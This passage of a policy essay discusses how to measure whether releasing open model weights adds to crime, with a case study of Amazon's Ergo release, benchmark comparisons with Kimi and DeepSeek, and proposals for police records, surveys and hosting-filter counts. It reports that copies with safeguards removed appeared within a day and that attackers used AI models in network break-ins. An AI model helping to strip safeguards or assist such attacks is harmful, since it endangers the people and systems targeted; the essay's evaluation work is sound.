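Opening access in stages, one group of languages at a time, gives the strongest evidence, especially if the developer chooses the order at random. Otherwise it will probably start with its largest markets, where crime may already be growing faster. If crime rises in the first group after it gains access, and later in the second group after it does, few explanations other than the model remain. The developer must still allow for offenders who hide their location. Staging also requires a hosted model with safeguards, so finding little added crime would not establish that the weights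 are safe to publish.

Abuse logs can partly fill that gap. A developer's records of refused requests show what users wanted to do but could not, and open weights would let many of those users go ahead. Researchers would need to check whether they gave up, rephrased the request or said they would use another model. The researchers could work inside the company on records with names removed, as researchers already do with medical data. If the developer gave them only a hand-picked set of cases, the results would have the same weakness as company abuse reports.

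Police crime records should include more than a yes or no on whether the offender used AI. Officers should record the model and version, how they identified it (from a device, an account record or only the victim's impression), and whether the offender had tried other tools. They should also distinguish "no AI" from "unknown", because treating blank entries as "no AI" would make AI use look rarer in forces that examine fewer devices. Even complete records would count the crimes that involved AI, which may differ from the number the model added. To help estimate that number, the records need to include the offender's earlier attempts, which a seized laptop often stores with dates.

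Survey agencies should ask about things victims can know, such as whether they heard a familiar voice, how many days the contact lasted and what language the offender used. They can also ask to see the message so researchers can run a detector on it. Tracking changes in these details requires many respondents. In Gallup's survey of 5,173 adults, only 472 described a household scam. To reliably detect a rise from 12% to 15% in the share of scams with some feature, a survey would need about 2,000 scam cases each year, or roughly 22,000 adults.

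Price data are easier to collect because the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre and several companies already copy criminal forums. Before a release, researchers would need to choose which services to follow and which to compare them with.

### Amazon's Ergo

On 1 December 2026, Amazon released Ergo, a model for programming and long autonomous tasks, and published its weights the same day (Amazon, 2026). *Amazon Ergo* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that by the next day people had posted copies with the safeguards removed on Hugging Face, a model-sharing site. The licence forbids this, as well as fraud and attacks on other people's systems, but someone planning a crime has little reason to obey it. Because the weights are public, Amazon can no longer widen access in stages or withdraw the model.

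The case for a small uplift rests on substitutes. The closest in ability is probably Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model:

| Measure | Ergo | Kimi K3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE (programming) | 74.2 | 77.9 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (programming) | 46.2 | 63.3 |
| Artificial Analysis index (general ability) | 38 | 47 |
| Amazon's private programming test | 65.4 | 58.6 |
| Time per task on Amazon's test | 14.3 minutes | 21.7 minutes |
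| Cost per task on Amazon's test | $1.41 | $1.58 |

Kimi scores higher on the three public measures, so an offender who can already use it gains little ability from Ergo. On Amazon's own test, Ergo does better and is faster and slightly cheaper. Speed could matter to someone attacking thousands of targets, but saving 17 cents a task probably won't turn many people to crime. *Amazon is entering the AI price wars* (Fried, 2026) lists open-weight models from Nvidia, Meta and Arcee AI among the other choices for American businesses that want a domestic supplier. If those models serve the same businesses nearly as well, the benefit of the release is smaller too.

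But Kimi may be the wrong comparison for crime. The attackers who used Artex in autumn 2026 mostly chose DeepSeek's cheap Flash models, and Cornelißen points out that Amazon did not compare Ergo with DeepSeek. A testing body such as the AI Security Institute could run both models, with their safeguards removed, in the same attack program against practice networks. RAND's test of an agent cost less than $20, so the computing need not be expensive. A large uplift would become more plausible if Ergo broke into networks that DeepSeek could not, but attackers would have little reason to switch if the two did equally well.

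Few beginners will run Ergo at home, because the smallest official version takes up 626 gigabytes and needs at least four of Nvidia's GB300 data-centre chips or eight of its B200s. Most offenders who want it would have to rent a server or pay a hosting company, so hosting companies are a good place to look for misuse. Amazon says its own hosting service, Bedrock, does not store customers' data, so researchers may find no conversations to examine. Amazon could instead count the requests that an automatic filter flags as fraud or hacking, and keep only the totals. Other hosts with more than $20 million in yearly revenue need a separate contract to offer Ergo, and Amazon could require the same counts from them.

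Simply comparing crime before and after Ergo's release would be misleading, since Ergo appeared during an existing surge in AI-assisted attacks and shortly before Christmas. But Ergo handles only text, so crimes it could help with, such as phishing and writing malicious code, can be compared with crimes that involve cloning a voice or making an abuse image, which it can't do. If text scams and hacking grew faster than voice scams over the following year, Ergo would be one possible cause, along with every other text model released in that period.

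Investigators would have to identify which model attackers used. The FBI has already examined copies of Artex that attackers controlled, and it could publish every few months what share of them use each model. Amazon and its critics could still register predictions about Ergo's share for June 2027. A share near zero would be good evidence that Ergo had added little to this kind of attack. A large share would count against the release only if attacks had also increased or become more successful, because attackers might have switched from DeepSeek to Ergo.

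None of these results could undo the release, but they could inform later decisions. According to Fried, Amazon regards Ergo as the first product of a new "production line" and plans more models. Amazon could offer the next model through Bedrock for several months before deciding whether to publish the weights, opening access language by language and counting the requests its filters refuse.
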